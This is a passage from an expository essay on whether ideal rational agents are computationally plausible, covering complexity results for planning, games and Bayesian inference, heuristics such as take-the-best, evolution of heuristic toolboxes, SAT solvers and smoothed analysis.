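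Even if evolution or years of practice had already found the optimal policy, the agent most likely couldn't carry it out with only polynomial time and memory. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis reached this conclusion by considering an agent with unlimited time to prepare. Considering only policies with a short description doesn't help much either. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best of these is easier than the general problem, on the usual assumptions, but still NP-hard.

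If the process has no last day, the problem becomes undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can decide, for every partially observable process without a time limit, whether some policy is worth more than a given amount. (AIXI, a proposed ideal agent for unknown environments, is also uncomputable, but for a different reason.) The undecidability result also covers agents that discount the future, but an algorithm can still find a nearly optimal policy for them. Suppose each day's reward is at most 10 and counts for 5% less than the previous day's. Everything after day 200 is then worth less than 0.01 in total, so the agent can ignore it and come within 0.01 of the optimum. However, planning 200 days ahead with two actions and two observations means looking at around $10^{120}$ situations.

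### Teams that can't share what they see

Two technicians now run the machine from separate rooms. Each reads a different gauge, and they can't talk once work begins. They share a goal and can agree on their policies beforehand. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long.

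We can no longer treat each history separately. When the first technician has seen "flawed, good", she doesn't know what her colleague has seen, so her best action depends on what he would do after each of his possible histories. His best actions depend on hers in the same way. If each technician has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are $2^{2046}$ pairs of policies for ten steps.

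Bernstein and colleagues' proof starts from a puzzle about covering a huge square board with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The board's width is written in binary, so about 30 digits describe a board with a billion squares along each side. The proof turns this puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one random square and must name a tile for it. They lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board. A team that always finds the best policies could therefore solve the puzzle. The difficult part of the proof is that the process has too few states to store both positions, so it makes the agents repeat them digit by digit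 and secretly checks one digit.

Theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so for teams the second premise of the argument against ideal agents holds without relying on any conjecture, at least in the sense that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

This remains true even if the two agents' observations would together reveal the exact state. If the agents could share everything they saw at every step, their problem would become a fully observed process, which can be solved in polynomial time. A model of a team or a firm therefore has to specify who can tell what to whom, and how soon. An economist who treats a firm as a single ideal agent assumes that its members communicate freely.

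| What the agent faces | Complexity | What rules out polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Visible states, listed in a table | P-complete | Nothing, as polynomial-time algorithms exist |
| Certain outcomes, short description | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| No observations, limited number of steps | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Partial observations, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
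| Partial observations, no time limit | Undecidable | Proven, as no algorithm exists at all |
| Two agents with separate observations, limited number of steps | NEXP-complete | Proven |

Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, but this is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

### Finding an equilibrium

An agent with an opponent has to consider the opponent's beliefs, including those about the agent itself. Van de Pol (2015), in *How Difficult is it to Think that you Think that I Think*, proved that one formal model of this ability is PSPACE-complete, although it is fixed-parameter tractable for some parameters. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead of modelling these chains of thought. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

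A train passenger can buy a ticket for 3 or travel without one, and the transport company can inspect the train at a cost of 2. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a fine of 30. No pair of definite choices is stable. If the passenger always buys a ticket, the company should stop inspecting, but then the passenger should stop buying tickets. In equilibrium, the company inspects with a probability of 1/10 and the passenger travels without a ticket with a probability of 1/15. The passenger then expects to pay 3 either way, and the company expects to earn the same whether or not it inspects.

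John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random, with whatever probabilities they like. His proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. In a two-player game, the probabilities are easy to work out once we know which set of actions each player sometimes uses. But if each player has 50 actions, there are about $10^{30}$ possible pairs of sets.

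There is probably no proof that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. Deciding whether the game has an equilibrium is trivial, because the answer is always yes, but finding one could still be hard. Suppose someone found a way to translate logical formulas into games so that any equilibrium of the game reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, because an equilibrium of its game would be such a proof and is easy to check. Most theorists consider this very unlikely.

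The right class for the problem is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Imagine a network of one-way streets in which at most one street leads into each junction and at most one leads out. We know a junction where a route starts, and we can run a short program to find the streets at any junction. Since the network is finite and routes can't merge, the route from our junction must end somewhere. The task is to find any dead end or another starting point. With $2^{100}$ junctions, following the route could take far too long. PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to this one.

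Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three or more players (full version 2009). With three players the exact probabilities can be irrational, so the task is to find them to a given precision. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved PPAD-completeness for two players. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Theorists doubt that one exists, but their doubt rests on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because PPAD problems might be easy even if NP-hard problems aren't.

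Players can't avoid this problem by reaching equilibrium through trial and error instead of calculation. If trial and error reached an equilibrium quickly in every game, we could simulate the players on a computer and find equilibria quickly that way. A better defence of equilibrium models is to restrict the games. If two players' interests are strictly opposed and the game comes as a table of payoffs, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. In general games given as payoff tables, it is still easy to find the best reply to a known strategy, but hard to find strategies that are best replies to each other.

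Some games have several equilibria, and an economist may want to predict that players will settle on a good one. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a certain payoff is NP-hard. The answer can be "no", so the obstacle to NP-hardness does not apply here.

### The factoring game

In the games so far, an equilibrium may be hard to compute, but an ideal player and a bounded player could still make the same moves. Eli Ben-Sasson, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai described a game in which this is hardly possible. Alice sends Bob a whole number. Bob wins if he can find its prime factors, and otherwise Alice wins.

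If Bob were an ideal agent, he would always win, because every number has a prime factorisation and he could find it effortlessly. In practice, he should expect to lose. As Aaronson points out, the school method multiplies two $n$-digit numbers in about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest known method for factoring takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with roughly the cube root of $n$. Most encryption on the internet has relied on this difference. An adviser using standard game theory would wrongly tell Alice that she can't win.

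A simple remedy is to give each player a time limit, say 10 seconds for Alice and 100 for Bob. But then a Bob who needs 101 seconds gets no credit at all, and the result depends on an arbitrary number. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, let the payoffs shrink gradually instead. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1, and after $t$ steps of computation a player keeps only the fraction

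$$(1-\delta)^t$$

of the payoff. The rate $\delta$ is small for a patient player or a fast computer. If a payoff loses half its value every second, $\delta$ is about $10^{-6}$ on a machine that takes a million steps a second and about $10^{-12}$ on one that takes a trillion. (This is one of several models that charge agents for computation.)

Suppose Alice has the slower of these machines and Bob the faster. Alice picks a random 50,000-bit number of a kind that is hard to factor. If this takes her about 50,000 steps, she keeps 95% of her payoff. By the usual estimate, the best known factoring method would need more than $10^{100}$ steps. Bob's payoff would shrink almost to zero long before he finished, so he does better to give up at once and take 1.

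Fortnow and Santhanam prove a general version of this for machines that keep getting faster, with Bob's speed growing as a fixed power of Alice's. If factoring is hard on average for some kind of number that Alice can generate quickly, she wins in some equilibrium. If factoring is easy on average for every such kind of number, and Bob's machine is fast enough, he wins in every equilibrium. This matches the common-sense view that the winner depends on how hard factoring is. A large enough quantum computer would let Bob win again, because it could run Shor's algorithm.

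Fortnow and Santhanam acknowledge two weaknesses in the solution. Even if factoring is hard, the game has another equilibrium in which Bob wins. Bob commits to factoring whatever he receives, however long it takes, so Alice gains nothing from sending a hard number and sends 2. Fortnow and Santhanam expect Alice to choose the equilibrium that suits her because she moves first. This is plausible, since Bob would lose almost everything by carrying out his threat if he did receive a hard number. But their definition of equilibrium doesn't exclude such threats.

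The other weakness is that the game penalizes players for computing time but not for the size of their programs. If Bob may choose a new program for each speed of machine, he can use one that contains a table of all the numbers Alice might send and their factors. Looking up a number takes little time, so Bob wins again, however hard factoring is. With Alice's discount rate at $10^{-6}$, the table would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ entries to cover numbers of up to a million binary digits. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore suggest also limiting program size. If the size may grow only polynomially, there is again an equilibrium in which Alice wins, unless polynomial-size circuits can factor a substantial share of all numbers.

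## Test the claim that a good enough answer saves the model

People rarely give up a model because of a hardness proof. They usually reply that minds were only ever supposed to approximate the optimum. That is probably true, but whether it saves the model depends on the kind of approximation, because some kinds are as hard as solving the problem exactly.

### Close to what?

The department with three posts does best with applicants B, C and E, who are worth 56.4 together. A, B and C are worth 55.7, which is 98.8% of the best value, but that choice includes A instead of E. Closeness in value is enough for an economist who studies how well departments do, but a psychologist who wants to predict whom they hire needs an answer that names nearly the same people.

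A method might also find the exact best answer with high probability, or find any answer above a set threshold. Kwisthout's *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (2015) adds closeness in rank, which means finding one of the best few answers. He argues that for a standard problem in Bayesian reasoning, approximation by value, structure, rank or probability of being right is intractable in general.

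Many guarantees of a nearly best answer can be ruled out by an argument that uses copies of the problem. Suppose a fast method always gets within five activities of the largest possible plan for Saturday. We make eleven copies of the list of activities, with no clashes between copies, and give them to the method as one long list. Its answer falls short by at most five activities in total, so at least six of the eleven copies have a perfect plan. The largest of the eleven plans therefore solves the original problem exactly. The same argument works against a method whose answer always differs from a best answer in at most five places. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, report that many models of thinking seem to allow copies to be combined in this way.

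The copying argument doesn't rule out a percentage guarantee, because the permitted error grows with the number of copies. NP-hard problems differ widely in how closely they can be approximated in this sense. Approximation works very well for the department that has a budget and no conflicts. With 30-digit salaries, the exact method needed a table of up to $10^{32}$ entries. If the department accepts 99% of the best value, it can exclude anyone it couldn't afford alone, then round each remaining applicant's value down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the highest value. For every total value, it then lists the lowest salary bill that achieves it. For 100 applicants this takes at most 100 million entries, however many digits the salaries have. Rounding loses at most 1% of the most valuable applicant's value, and the best set is worth at least as much as that applicant, so the department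 loses at most 1% of the best value.

Whether we can quickly find a good enough plan for Saturday depends on whether we count the activities we drop or the ones we keep. We can pick any two activities that clash, drop both, and repeat until no clashes remain. Every valid plan must drop at least one activity from each of these pairs, so this method drops at most twice as many as necessary. But if 100 activities form 50 clashing pairs, it drops all of them, while the best plan keeps 50. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to keep even 1% of the largest possible number.

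Asking only for a good chance of the best answer doesn't help much either. If a method found a best plan for every list with a probability of just 1%, we could run it 1,000 times and keep the largest plan. The chance of missing the best one would be about 0.00004. We would then have a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which most theorists consider impossible. (A method that is right on most lists, but always fails on some, is a different matter and depends on which lists people meet.)

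Randomness can help when the model requires a sample instead of a number. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can quickly draw samples from some distributions whose probabilities it can't quickly calculate. So a theory in which people imagine a few likely outcomes may be tractable even if a theory in which they calculate the odds is not.

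### Why satisficing can be as hard as optimising

Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that meets its aspiration level. This can be as hard as finding the best option. The NP-hardness proof for the department was already about whether some set of applicants is worth at least $k$, and $k$ is an aspiration level. A satisficer that could quickly meet any achievable level could also quickly find the best set, by trying for 1 point, then 2, then 3, until it failed. With $n$ applicants worth one point each, this takes at most $n + 1$ attempts.

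A low aspiration level can be easy to meet. If none of 100 activities clashes with more than three others, we can keep one, drop everything that clashes with it, and repeat. Each round uses up at most four activities, so we always end up with at least 25. Finding 25 compatible activities therefore takes almost no search, but finding 45 may be hard. Simon's chooser lowers its level when good options are scarce, which keeps the search short but means the theory no longer guarantees an outcome of any particular quality.

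Some problems are hard even when the threshold is low. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) discusses one of these, the search for the most probable explanation. Given some observations and a network of probabilities, the agent has to mark every hypothesis on a list as true or false so that the combination is as probable as possible. For the colleague who is late, the best explanation is snow without a strike, with a probability of 0.37. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.25 would also accept a strike without snow (0.26) or neither (0.30).

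Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard. Four years later, Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi proved that finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard. Shimony also showed that, for any threshold between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability reaches the threshold, a result Kwisthout and colleagues call "even more sobering".

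Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no hypotheses and the evidence fits only one combination of them. That combination has a probability of 1 and all the others have a probability of 0, so an agent that would settle for a probability of 1% has to find the same answer as one that wants the best. Knowing that only one combination fits doesn't make it much easier to find. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that a fast method for formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment would give a fast randomised method for SAT in general.

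Kwisthout and colleagues were responding to psychologists who admitted that their Bayesian models were intractable but assumed that people could approximate them. Programs that approximate these models often run quickly, and the letter's explanation is that the programs do well on a limited range of inputs, while the models are meant to cover all inputs. The remedy is to write the limit into the model, but a limit such as a small treewidth makes even the exact answer tractable, so approximation is no longer what makes the model plausible. Much less is known about limits that would make only the approximate answer tractable, which Kwisthout (2016) studies in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

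### The trouble with "people use a heuristic"

A heuristic is a fast procedure with no guarantee that its answer is the best or close to it. Suppose a psychologist claims that people fit as many activities as possible into Saturday by repeatedly dropping the activity that clashes with the most others. One Saturday, a festival clashes with a swim, a film and a lunch. The swim also clashes with a haircut, the film with a concert and the lunch with a football match.

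The heuristic drops the festival first because it clashes with three other activities. It then has to drop one activity from each of the three pairs that still clash, which leaves three activities. The best plan drops the swim, the film and the lunch instead, and keeps four activities, including the festival. The person's behaviour can't confirm both accounts, because going to the festival would rule out the heuristic and staying away would rule out the theory that they choose the largest plan.

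Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) call explanations of this kind "dysfunctional" in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. The heuristic exactly computes a function of its own. If people use the heuristic, that function is the correct computational-level model, and the psychologist should drop the old one. To keep the old model as an approximation, the psychologist has to prove how far the two models can differ.

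The psychologist also cannot treat the differences as a handful of exceptions. If a polynomial-time heuristic were wrong on only finitely many inputs, we could store the correct answers to those inputs in a table. The heuristic and the table together would solve the hard problem exactly in polynomial time. So if P and NP differ, the heuristic must be wrong on infinitely many inputs.

A reviewer of the 2014 paper suggested a milder position, that we may not yet know which function people compute and could use the ideal as a working hypothesis until we do. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this and agree that intractable models sometimes lead to useful research. They object only to treating the intractability as permanently irrelevant. This seems a fair compromise. Physicists also use false idealisations, but they know roughly at which pressures the ideal gas law fails. Someone who uses an ideal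 agent in the same way should also be able to say when it fails.

### Behaving "as if"

Economists have an older defence, which is to judge a theory only by its predictions. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he plays as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls, even though he knows none of it.

Psychologists adopted a similar defence for rational analysis, a method John Anderson proposed in 1990. The researcher specifies the purpose and environment of a mental ability, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour and compares it with the data. Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues later wrote that "minimal" can sometimes mean no assumptions at all. They compared the optimal behaviour to aerodynamics, which helps explain why birds can fly even though they know nothing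 about it. People likewise don't need to calculate what is optimal and "simply have to use successful algorithms".

Van Rooij and colleagues go through five things that "as if" could mean here and argue that none of them avoids the problem.

| What people do when they behave "as if" they optimised | Reply |
|---|---|
| They reach the answer by a physical process other than computation | No known physical process solves NP-hard problems efficiently, despite claims about soap bubbles and folding proteins |
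| They compute it unconsciously, or in a way that looks nothing like probability theory | The hardness applies to every algorithm, whatever it looks like |
| They rely on computations that evolution or learning has already done | Most abilities have to deal with inputs that nobody has met before |
| They use a heuristic | The heuristic computes a different function |
| They approximate the optimum | Many intractable functions are also intractable to approximate, so this needs a proof in each case |

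The second reply's claim that a tractable algorithm "cannot exist, in principle" is stronger than the evidence allows. According to a footnote in the paper, the claim depends on P and NP being different, which has not been proved.

The third reply is the most important because the comparison with a bird is so appealing. Wings took millions of years to evolve, but a bird can use the same pair all its life, whereas a planner gets a new problem every Saturday. Thirty activities can clash in $2^{435}$ patterns, or about $10^{131}$, so no brain could store a ready-made plan for each. Evolution could have produced a general method instead, but the planner would have to run it on every new list, and the hardness proof applies to that method.

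This criticism applies less to Friedman's billiard player than to most ideal agents. Working out where a struck ball will go takes little computation, so the player could produce the right answers by some other tractable method. If P and NP differ, no tractable method computes an NP-hard function correctly on every input, so the prediction that an agent will always give the right answer must fail on some inputs.

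Van Rooij and colleagues do accept one version of "as if". If people's ordinary inputs share some feature that makes an intractable function easy to compute, people can compute it on those inputs and look as if they computed it on all inputs. As with fixed-parameter tractability, the researcher has to name the feature and show that ordinary inputs have it. Experiments can then test the "as if" claim, since people should start to make mistakes on inputs that lack the feature.

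### Fast and frugal heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer avoids the dilemma by giving up the ideal. He proposes that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to certain environments. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes a typical heuristic as having rules for searching for information, stopping the search and deciding. In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer complains that economists turned Simon's bounded rationality into optimisation under constraints, which Simon never meant.

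The best-known example, take-the-best, decides which of two German cities is larger. It goes through a list of yes-or-no cues, such as whether the city has a team in the national football league, stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, and picks the city with the "yes" as the larger. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) illustrates it with three cities, listed in order of size.

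| City | Football team | State capital | Single letter on licence plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Yes | Yes | No |
| Essen | No | No | Yes |
| Düsseldorf | No | Yes | Yes |

Take-the-best orders the cues by how often each is right when the two cities differ on it. The football cue is right both times, the capital cue one time out of two, and the licence-plate cue never. In this order, the heuristic gets two of the three comparisons right. It wrongly ranks Düsseldorf as larger than Essen, but no order of these cues avoids that error. In the reverse order, it gets all three comparisons wrong.

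Take-the-best checks each cue at most once, and its method for ordering the cues is also fast. In computer simulations with nine cues, it made as many correct judgements as standard methods in psychology, and more than some. But its order isn't always the best one, and Schmitt and Martignon proved that finding the best order is NP-hard. A computer can try all 362,880 orders of nine cues, but 30 cues have about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a number of errors within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

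Schmitt and Martignon also found a method that works better than take-the-best. It picks the cue that is right most often, removes the comparisons that this cue settles, and then ranks the remaining cues again on the comparisons that are left. If some order of the cues makes no errors, this method always finds one, while take-the-best can miss it.

They proved another guarantee for a method that keeps the cues in any given order but may reverse what a cue indicates, so that "no" counts as a sign of a larger city. The method looks at the comparisons each cue settles and reverses the cue if it is wrong more often than right. It makes at least half as many correct judgements as the best possible order and reversals would. This guarantee is weak, because tossing a coin also gets half the comparisons right on average. If the best strategy makes one error in 100 comparisons, a method with this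 guarantee may make 50.

Take-the-best could still describe how people judge cities, since the theory never required the best order of cues. But these results undermine the stronger claim that people generally learn a nearly optimal order from experience. Schmitt and Martignon showed that, under a standard definition of efficient learning, no learner can reliably come close to the best order in polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can also solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

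### Did evolution do the search beforehand?

Someone or something has to put the right heuristics in the toolbox. Gigerenzer calls the toolbox a "Darwinian-inspired theory" (quoted in *More Thumbs Than Rules*), and its defenders usually credit evolution, learning or both with filling it. In 2018, Maria Otworowska and colleagues asked how hard this job is. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends their result.

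In the model used by Otworowska and colleagues, an environment is a list of situations, each with certain events that occur and certain actions that are satisfactory. A heuristic checks for one event after another until a result triggers an action, and takes a default action if none does. A toolbox contains several such heuristics and another that selects among them. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that picks a satisfactory action in at least a given share of situations. Otworowska and colleagues proved that this task is NP-hard for any fixed share above zero.

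The proof starts from the office question, where one picks at most $k$ people so that everybody else has a friend among them. In a simple version with a single heuristic, each person becomes both an event and a situation. In Ann's situation, her own event and her friends' events occur, and the satisfactory action is to act. We add an empty situation, in which no event occurs and the satisfactory action is to wait. The heuristic may check at most $k$ events. If none of them occurs in Ann's situation, the heuristic responds the same way there as in the empty situation, so it gets one of the two wrong. To be right in every situation, it must therefore check the events of at most $k$ people who solve the office question.

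We can extend this to a target of 10% by adding nine hopeless situations, in which no action is satisfactory, for every existing one. No toolbox can then score above 10%, and it reaches 10% only by getting every original situation right. As with the 100 hypotheses, the target looks modest but is the maximum possible score. But if there are only two actions and every situation has at least one satisfactory action, an agent that always takes the more successful action is right at least half the time without any search. Low targets are therefore hard only if many situations are hopeless or the agent has many actions to choose from, which weakens the result as an objection to heuristics that are merely decent.

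Rich and colleagues consider two ways of making evolution's task easier. One is to assume that a good enough toolbox exists, but finding it is still NP-hard. The other is to let the environment change slowly, so that evolution only has to repair a toolbox that already works. Repair is hard too, because a fast repair method could build a toolbox from scratch by starting with an almost empty environment, adding one event, action or situation at a time, and repairing the toolbox after each step. A small change in the environment can require a complete rearrangement of the toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

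*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to two rivals of the toolbox. Massive modularity is the theory that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, and resource-rational analysis weighs the quality of a decision against the resources used to make it. In each case the finished mind can act quickly, but finding one that does well enough on average is NP-hard. An ideal agent is easy to evolve in the paper's model, because a short program that tries every option works in any environment, but the agent must then run an enormous search at every decision.

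Rich and colleagues argue that luck is a poor explanation for evolution's success in producing us, just as it would be for a coin that lands tails 100 times in a row. Evolution's use of random variation is unlikely to explain it either. Even if evolution had tested $10^{40}$ designs, it could have tried every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no features.

A better reply is that evolution never had to solve the general problem. NP-hardness concerns a method that works for every environment, while our ancestors lived in only a few. Natural selection also has no fixed target, because an organism only has to do better than its competitors. Rich and colleagues answer that heuristics with no minimum standard of success can hardly count as rational. That is a good answer to the claim that evolution made us rational, but not to the weaker claim that it gave us some useful heuristics. They also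 accept that the hardness may come from environments that never arise, and suggest that the real world is probably "friendly" to evolution and to thinking, but they want an account of what makes it so.

The critics have proved that approximation, satisficing and evolution don't automatically make a model tractable. They haven't shown that people fail to approximate an ideal on the problems they meet in practice. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have shown that simple heuristics can do as well as much more demanding methods in particular environments, but not that evolution or learning reliably finds those heuristics. The burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a model holds approximately. They need to say how they measure closeness to the ideal, give a method that gets close enough, and specify the inputs for which it does so.

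## Check whether the hard cases arise, and what people do with them

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst inputs and doesn't show how common they are. An agent that meets one every thousand years can still have a good method for daily use. So the argument against ideal agents needs separate evidence for its third premise, that the agent meets inputs that are both large and hard.

### Formulas with a million variables

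To check a chip design for a certain error, engineers write a formula that is satisfiable exactly if the error can occur. These formulas often have hundreds of thousands of variables, and some have millions. A truth table for a million variables would have about $10^{301{,}030}$ lines, yet computers solve many such formulas in minutes.

A modern solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If a condition can be satisfied in three ways and earlier guesses have ruled out two, the third must hold. That often settles another condition, so a single guess can fix thousands of variables. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a new condition that forbids the combination. Suppose it has guessed that 50 people will come to a dinner, and having both Ann and Dora there is enough to cause the contradiction. It adds the condition "Ann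 or Dora stays away", which rules out the quarter of all guest lists that include both.

Programmers compare their solvers every year at the SAT Competition. In 2025, MallobSat won among programs that use many processors at once, solving 337 formulas in runs of up to 1,000 seconds. Its closest rivals solved 334 and 331. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), a note from the research group behind the program, reports that MallobSat ran on 64 threads and did best on unsatisfiable formulas, which a solver can't settle by finding one assignment that works.

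Solvers still fail on some inputs, and which inputs are hard depends partly on the solver. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, lists the results of a 2025 contest on a related problem, where the conditions can contain sums of numbers. In one category, the best program solved 172 of 208 inputs. All the programs together solved 201, including 29 that the best one didn't.

Researchers have several partial explanations for why solvers succeed, but none reliably predicts which formulas a solver will finish. So anyone who defends a model by pointing to solvers can't say which property of the inputs the agent is supposed to rely on.

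### Where random formulas become hard

Random formulas are easier to understand. To make one for 3-SAT, we build each condition by picking three variables and tossing a coin for each to decide whether it has to be true or false. A condition then rules out one assignment in eight. With $n$ variables and $m$ conditions, the average number of satisfying assignments is

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

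The average number of solutions falls below 1 once there are more than about 5.19 conditions per variable, so well above that ratio almost no formula is satisfiable. But the shift from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas happens at a lower ratio. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, give 4.267 as the best current estimate for very large formulas. Between the two ratios, most formulas have no solutions, but a few have so many that the average stays above 1.

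Formulas near the critical ratio are the hardest for their size. Almost any sensible series of guesses works when there are far fewer conditions, and a bad guess soon leads to a contradiction when there are far more. Near the critical ratio, a solver may fix many variables before reaching a contradiction caused by one of its first guesses. But formulas above the ratio are only relatively easy. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at a fixed ratio, the usual kind of proof that such a formula has no solution grows exponentially with the number of variables.

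Other NP-hard problems have similar thresholds, and computer scientists look near them for difficult test cases. For example, Solnon's *Anytime and Exact Search for Planning Problems* (2025) compares route-planning programs on a new collection of hard problems from the transition zone. But formulas near the threshold are hard on average only if they are drawn at random in the prescribed way. Franco and colleagues leave open whether this measure of difficulty also works for the problems people meet in real life.

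### Adding a little noise

Linear programming is the task of choosing the best quantities within limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the labour and materials it has. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner of the region of possible plans and moves along its edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. It usually needs few moves, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a slightly squashed cube in $n$ dimensions on which the method visits all $2^n$ corners, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 products.

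Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained in 2004 why nobody runs into such cubes by accident. In their smoothed analysis, an opponent picks the worst input $x$, and then every number in it receives a small random error of typical size $\sigma$. If $T$ is the running time and $g$ stands for the random errors before scaling, the smoothed running time is

$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\bigl[\,T(x + \sigma g)\,\bigr]$$

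When $\sigma$ is 0, this measure is the ordinary worst case, and when $\sigma$ is very large, it is close to an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, this measure is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\sigma$. Slow inputs exist, but they are so isolated that slight measurement errors almost always move the agent's input away from them.

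Other methods already put linear programming in P, so this result changes the assessment of one method, not of the problem's difficulty. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking soon studied the effect of noise on harder problems, in which one selects items to maximise a total value. They showed that noise in the numbers makes such a problem tractable on average exactly when a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, possibly a randomised one, solves it. The knapsack problem has such an algorithm, so noise makes it tractable in this sense. The Saturday problem most likely doesn't, even if we give the activities different and slightly uncertain values, because noise in the values doesn't change which activities clash. An economist can therefore defend a model with a budget by saying that "real data are messy", but that is a poor defence of a model with conflicts.

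### Problems that are hard on ordinary inputs

A code that is hard to break only in the worst case would be useless, because people choose their keys at random. Cryptographers therefore need problems whose typical inputs are hard.

One of their favourites is recovering the exponent of a power of 2 from the remainder after division by a prime number. For example, $2^6 = 64$ leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11. Recovering the exponent 6 from the remainder 9 is easy here, but nobody knows a fast method for ordinary computers when a suitable prime with a thousand digits replaces 11.

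If we had a fast method that worked for only 1% of the remainders, we could use it for all of them. Given the remainder 9, we multiply by a random power of 2, say $2^3 = 8$, which makes 72 and leaves a remainder of 6. If the method returns 9 as the exponent for 6, we subtract 3 and get 6, the exponent for our original remainder. If it fails, we try another random power. Each attempt replaces our remainder with a random one, and we can check every answer, so after 500 attempts the chance of failure is below 1%. So for any given prime, either some fast method works for all remainders or every fast method fails on nearly all of them.

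Nobody has proved anything like this for an NP-hard problem. Even if P and NP differ, every problem in NP might be easy on typical inputs, a possibility that Russell Impagliazzo called Heuristica in 1995. Many codes have resisted attack, which suggests that we don't live in Heuristica but doesn't prove it.

People rarely have to break codes in daily life, so a psychologist can reasonably set these inputs aside. Doing so is riskier in a model of competition or fraud. In the factoring game, Alice sends Bob a hard number because she profits when he fails, and she can easily find one.

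### Saying which inputs the model is about

Van Rooij answers the objection that the worst case may not matter by arguing that a problem without its hard inputs is a restricted problem, which has its own worst case. The restriction should then be part of the model, as it was for the department whose conflicts always form rings.

Van Rooij also argues that worst-case and average-case analysis often agree. A search for one particular subset among all $2^n$ has to check every subset at worst and about half of them on average, which is still exponential. This is true of exhaustive search, but the success of satisfiability solvers shows that it is a poor guide to cleverer methods. She accepts that the two analyses can differ if some inputs are much more likely than others. Since the probabilities are often impossible to find out, she suggests leaving out the very unlikely inputs and analysing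 the worst case of the rest.

For the Saturday problem, a psychologist might propose that activities clash only when their times overlap. This restriction makes the problem easy. We pick the activity that ends first, drop everything that overlaps with it, and repeat. No other first choice leaves more of the day free, so none allows more activities in total. Most of the work is sorting the activities by end time, which takes a computer a fraction of a second even for a million of them.

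The restriction can also be tested, because some patterns of clashes can't arise from times alone. On the Saturday in question, a festival clashed with a swim, a film and a lunch, and each of these three clashed with a different further activity. The swim, the film and the lunch don't clash with each other, so they happen one after another. The festival overlaps all three, so it must last throughout the middle one. Anything that overlaps the middle one would then overlap the festival too, but the three further activities don't clash with the festival. If people's diaries contain lists like this, some of their clashes have other causes, such as two drivers sharing a car.

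An experimenter could also check whether people make more mistakes on lists that don't satisfy the restriction than on lists that do, with the same number of activities and clashes in both.

When nobody can name the restriction, as with the chip designers' formulas, the modeller can instead make a statistical claim, such as that a method finishes within a minute on 95% of the inputs from a given source. The average running time is less suitable. If one input in a million takes a trillion steps and the rest take a thousand, the average is about a million steps, even though the agent nearly always finishes in a thousand.

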